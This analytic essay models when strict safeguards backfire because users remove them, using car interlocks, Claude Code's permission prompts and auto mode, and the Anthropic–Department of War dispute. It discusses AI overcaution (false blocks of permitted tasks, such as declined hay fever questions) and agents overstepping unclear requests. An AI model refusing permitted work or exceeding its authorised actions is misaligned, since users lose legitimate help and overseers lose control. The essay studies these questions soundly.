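| Refusals in open-weight models | Anyone with the skill | The public | No | Not shown |
| Human approval of an AI tool's advice | Developers and users | Users and the public | Yes, but competitors may not follow | Unclear, as many people want the work done for them |
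| Penalty on an agent's side effects | The operator, by design | Nobody, in simulations | Yes | Yes, the agent did nothing |

People remove safeguards even when they bear the risk themselves. A third of drivers with interlocks reported that theirs was disabled, and safety specialists in Germany estimated that people had tampered with the safeguards on more than a quarter of machines. People may remove safeguards more often when the risk falls on someone else, but there are no comparable removal rates for hospital alarms or open-weight models.

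Putting a safeguard back was usually easy once someone decided to do it, though at Guam that decision came only after two and a half years and a crash. It is harder with uncensored models, because copies stay in circulation, and with the seat belt interlock, because NHTSA is still not allowed to require it.

The evidence about causes is strongest where the people responsible gave their reasons, as drivers, Uber and the rig's chief electrician did. It is weakest for open-weight models, because people have many motives for using them besides avoiding overcautious safeguards.

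### Disputes over authority

Customers can also leave because they reject a safeguard's rules, even if the safeguard applies them correctly. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that barred the US Department of War from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. It cancelled Anthropic's contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed.

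A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September by two votes to one. According to the majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted over a contract term the department considered essential, not over the company's support for regulating AI.

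The two sides argued mainly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* presents the government's argument that officials accountable to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the judge who later dissented called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

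The legal outcome is still open. In August, a judge in California found a parallel designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

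One way to separate such a dispute from a complaint about overcaution is to imagine a safeguard that never misapplies its own rules. It would have allowed the hay fever questions that Fable 5 declined, so those users would have had no complaint. It would still have blocked help with domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon would still have objected. The same dispute can involve both problems. If Claude's restrictions stopped any task that the contract allowed, that was a false block, which a more accurate safeguard would have prevented.

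The department's decision to leave still affects safety, because its next supplier may set no such limits. But it would probably have left even if there had been fewer false blocks, so the case is poor evidence that Claude was too cautious.

### A model of strictness and removal

A simple model shows when a stricter safeguard backfires. Let c be how strict the safeguard is, r the removal rate, h the average harm among people who keep the safeguard, and h₀ the average harm among people without it. Both r and h depend on c. The overall harm is

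H(c) = (1 − r)·h + r·h₀

Suppose that harm without the safeguard is 100, and that an operator can choose among three settings. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Harm with the safeguard (h) | Removal rate (r) | Overall harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 5% | 43 |
| Moderate | 20 | 20% | 36 |
| Strict | 10 | 50% | 55 |

The strict setting best protects the people who keep it, but it gives the worst overall result. Anyone who tested the settings only on those people would choose the wrong one.

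The harm a setting prevents is (1 − r)·(h₀ − h), the share of people who keep the safeguard times the harm it prevents for each of them. This is 57 for the mild setting, 64 for the moderate one and 45 for the strict one. A stricter setting backfires when the share of people who keep it falls by a larger proportion than the protection it gives each of them rises. Going from moderate to strict raises the protection by an eighth, from 80 to 90, but cuts the share who keep it by three eighths, from 80% to 50%. The strict setting would prevent more harm than the moderate one only if fewer than about 29% of people removed it.

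For a small increase in strictness, the condition for backfiring is

r′·(h₀ − h) > (1 − r)·(−h′)

where r′ and h′ are the rates at which r and h change as c rises. The left side is the protection lost by the extra people who remove the safeguard. The right side is the improvement for everyone who keeps it.

Making a safeguard stricter is less likely to help when it already works well, because less harm is left to prevent and each person who removes it loses more protection. In the example, even a perfect safeguard would prevent less harm than the moderate setting if more than 36% of people removed it.

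The model also assumes that h falls as the safeguard gets stricter. Alarm fatigue can make that assumption false, so a stricter safeguard may do worse even if nobody removes it.

### One switch for several layers

In the basic model, a safeguard can do worse than a milder one but never worse than none, because the people who remove it only go back to h₀. If they also lose other protections when they remove it, the safeguard can do worse than none.

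Suppose harm would be 100 without safeguards, and the existing safeguards, which nobody turns off, reduce it to 40. A developer adds a safeguard that would reduce harm to 30, but it annoys 20% of users enough that they turn it off. If they can turn off just the new safeguard, overall harm falls to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32. If one switch controls all the safeguards, those users lose the old ones too, and overall harm rises from 40 to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44. With a single switch, the new safeguard reduces overall harm only if fewer than about 14% of users turn the safeguards off.

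The interlock had this problem, because most drivers who no longer had a working one had also lost the light and buzzer. Claude Code's bypass mode also turns off all the permission checks together. Auto mode gives users more choice but keeps some of the problem. Its classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and Anthropic lets organisations add their own absolute rules. A user with a good reason to break one of these rules can run the command by hand, which keeps the other checks on, or switch out of auto mode. An organisation that adds many such rules may find that more of its staff switch out of auto mode.

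### Who removes the safeguard

The people who remove a safeguard may be unusually careful or unusually dangerous. Suppose the average harm without any safeguard is still 100, and each setting prevents the same fraction of harm as before. The people who remove the safeguard would each cause harm of 20 if they were careful, or 180 if they were dangerous. Everyone else's harm is set so that the average stays at 100.

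| Setting | Typical people remove it | Careful people remove it | Dangerous people remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 43 | 41 | 45 |
| Moderate | 36 | 23 | 49 |
| Strict | 55 | 19 | 91 |

If the people who remove the safeguard are the careful ones, the strict setting becomes the best, even though half of users remove it. If they are the dangerous ones, the mild setting is slightly better than the moderate one, and the strict setting prevents almost nothing. The best setting depends on the share of the danger that comes from people who remove the safeguard, which can be very different from their share of users.

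The evidence is mixed. The drivers most exposed to crashes were the most likely to report that their interlock was disabled. But most users who switch to another chat model because of false blocks are harmless, so losing them adds little risk.

Malicious users, the people who matter most here, may leave no matter how strict the safeguard is. If they do, making it milder does not bring them back. The argument from removal applies only when strictness is what causes the removal.

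### Precedents in regulation

Economists have studied a similar problem with pollution and safety standards. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser's *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979) considers an agency that lacks the resources to make every firm comply. Jones's *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (1989) summarises their advice that, in most circumstances, the agency should choose a less strict standard than it would if it could get full compliance.

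Suppose three factories each expect to pay $10,000 in fines if they break a pollution standard by any amount. A standard that requires a 50% cut in emissions would cost them $4,000, $7,000 and $9,000, so all three comply. An 80% cut would cost $8,000, $15,000 and $20,000. The first factory still complies, but the other two save money by cutting nothing and paying the fine. If the factories are the same size, the average cut falls from 50% to about 27%.

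Jones shows that this advice depends on the shape of the penalty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser assumed a fixed penalty for any violation, which gives a factory no reason to comply partly. If the expected fine is instead $200 for each percentage point by which a factory misses the standard, a factory that falls short keeps cutting until the next point would cost more than $200. A stricter standard doesn't change that stopping point, so no factory gives up, and factories that can still cut for less than $200 a point cut more.

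A safeguard that people can only keep or remove works like the fixed fine, since a person who can't tolerate all of it will remove it. A safeguard with adjustable limits is closer to the graduated fine. A nurse who can raise one patient's heart-rate limit has less reason to turn the alarm off, and a programmer who can approve one harmless command has less reason to approve every command. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody fines people for loosening a safeguard, and they may loosen it until it gives no protection.

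Strict rules can also discourage regulators from acting. In *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that overregulation produces underregulation. If a law demands extremely strict limits on every substance an agency regulates, officials may avoid regulating most of them, because each new rule would be very expensive and hard to defend. A few hazards are then severely controlled, while many others are not controlled at all. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 called for limits on hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", but by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency had set limits for only seven pollutants.

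The political scientist John Mendeloff had made a similar argument about toxic substances in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981). He agreed with the Reagan administration that many standards were so strict that their costs exceeded their benefits. But he thought there was probably also too little control, and that overly strict standards were one reason for it. Milder standards might let an agency cover many more substances, so he was not simply arguing for less regulation.

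In 1990, Congress changed the approach to air pollutants by listing 189 of them and having the agency base its initial limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. Many more limits followed. That fits Sunstein's account, but Congress also set deadlines, which alone could have sped up the work.

The repeal of the interlock is a close parallel, because a strict requirement led to NHTSA losing the power to require a longer buzzer. But the repeal was more abrupt than the gradual increase in r we would expect from the model, since one law removed the requirement for all future cars, including those of people who would have kept the device.

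### The break-even point for coding agents

Real figures for Claude Code allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose 1,000 dangerous commands are spread evenly over all sessions. A quarter of sessions skip the permission prompts, so 250 of the commands run unchecked. If people refuse 13.6% of the other 750, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 102. The prompts therefore catch about 10% of the 1,000 commands.

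Of the 898 commands that get through, 648 appear in a prompt that somebody approves, so most of the failures don't come from people turning the prompts off. If Anthropic made the prompts impossible to turn off, people would still catch only 136 of the 1,000, and perhaps fewer, since they would have more prompts to answer.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If users dropped it in a quarter of sessions too, it would stop about 668 of the 1,000. It does as well as the prompts when

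(1 − r) × 0.89 = 0.102

which gives r ≈ 0.885. Auto mode therefore catches more dangerous commands unless users drop it in more than about 88% of sessions. This assumes that everyone who drops it has no check at all. If they went back to the prompts, auto mode would come out ahead at any removal rate.

The break-even point depends heavily on how well people review commands. If programmers were four times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands when prompted, and auto mode would lose its advantage once users dropped it in about 54% of sessions. Auto mode may also do worse in practice. Ji and colleagues found that it caught only 19% of the actions that overstepped deliberately unclear requests. If auto mode catches 19% and the prompts still catch 10%, the break-even point is about 46%, although people might also do worse on such requests.

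Another assumption is that danger is spread evenly across sessions. If people mostly use bypass mode on isolated machines, the sessions with prompts contain more than three quarters of the danger, and the prompts catch slightly more than 10% of the total. The effect is small because, at the testers' rate, prompts can never catch more than 13.6%. Auto mode would have a more serious problem if users turned it off mainly for risky work, such as changes to a live database. Most of the danger could then go unchecked even with a low removal rate.

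The calculation also assumes a fixed number of dangerous commands, but people may give an agent more work when it interrupts them less. With a quarter of sessions unchecked, auto mode lets through 332 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, compared with 898 for the prompts. Auto mode would therefore have to lead to about 2.7 times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is a far smaller increase, though the number of commands could rise faster than the number of finished changes.

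Counting commands gives every mistake equal weight. One action that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors, while other dangerous commands might delete a single folder. If the 11% that auto mode misses included the most destructive commands, auto mode would prevent less than 89% of the harm.

These assumptions could change the break-even point considerably, but the actual removal rate would have to be very high to reverse the result. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so it could check whether people keep auto mode by comparing the share of sessions in bypass mode before and after the change.

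### Rare catastrophes

A common defence of strict safeguards is that one catastrophe can do more harm than an enormous number of false blocks. If a false block costs a user $1 of time and a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, a safeguard is worth its cost if it prevents at least one catastrophe for every ten billion false blocks. Anthropic used this argument to defend the wide safety margin at Fable 5's launch.

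The argument is a sound reply to complaints about inconvenience, but it doesn't address the concern about removal. If every harm in the first example were a million times greater, the moderate setting would still be the safest, because the strict one would still lose half its users. High stakes justify giving up more useful work for safety, but if people respond to a strict safeguard by removing it, the operator ends up with less useful work and less safety.

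High stakes make it more important to know which users leave because of strict safeguards. A laboratory that could cause a pandemic matters more to safety than a million people with questions about hay fever. If only the people with hay fever questions leave, the strict setting is still safer. But it could increase the risk if it also makes legitimate laboratories move dangerous work to a system with no safeguards, even if few users leave.

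### Safeguards that users cannot strip

People who use a model on its developer's servers cannot remove its safeguards, but they can switch to another system. Harm among those who switch depends on what the new system can do, so h₀ no longer applies to them.

Suppose the only alternative is a much weaker model, and people who switch to it cause harm of 30 instead of 100. With the removal rates of the first example, overall harm is 39.5 for the mild setting, 22 for the moderate one and 20 for the strict one. The strict setting is now the best, and it remains better than the moderate one as long as the harm from people who switch is below about 37.

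A developer with a clear lead can therefore be stricter than one with close competitors. The best threshold may also change when a rival releases a new model, even if the developer's own users and safeguards stay the same. This is a reason for developers to review their thresholds regularly, and for competitors to agree on a minimum level of protection against the worst misuse. A shared minimum would not cover uncensored models, so it would protect most while the best open-weight models were still much less capable than the competitors' models.

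When a hosted safeguard annoys users, complaints and lost sales can still lead the developer to loosen it, and the change then affects everybody at once.

### When removal becomes an excuse

The argument that people will only turn a safeguard off is convenient for a company that already wants fewer safeguards. Anyone can make this prediction about any safeguard, and an operator who loosens one early never finds out whether people would have turned it off.

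An operator can partly check the case for loosening a safeguard without forecasting how many users would remove the new version. The operator can assume that nobody would remove it, then compare its overall harm with that of the current version at its current removal rate. In the first example, the moderate setting gives overall harm of 36, and the mild setting would give 40 even with no removals, so no claim about users' behaviour could justify moving from moderate to mild on safety grounds. Moving from strict to moderate passes this test, since harm could fall from 55 to as little as 20, but the operator still has to show that the removal rate would fall far enough to reduce overall harm.

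In the 1975 cars, the reminder that lasted only four to eight seconds fails the test. Hardly anyone disabled it, but reported belt use was much lower than in cars with interlocks. The continuous buzzer passes because reported belt use was higher with it than with the interlock. An operator should have at least a comparison like this before claiming that a milder safeguard is safer.

An operator can also reduce removals without more misses by improving the detector or letting people turn off one layer at a time. An operator that loosens a safeguard should publish both the miss rate and the removal rate, before and after the change. A fall in complaints or removals alone could mean that the safeguard has become more accurate or that it now catches little.
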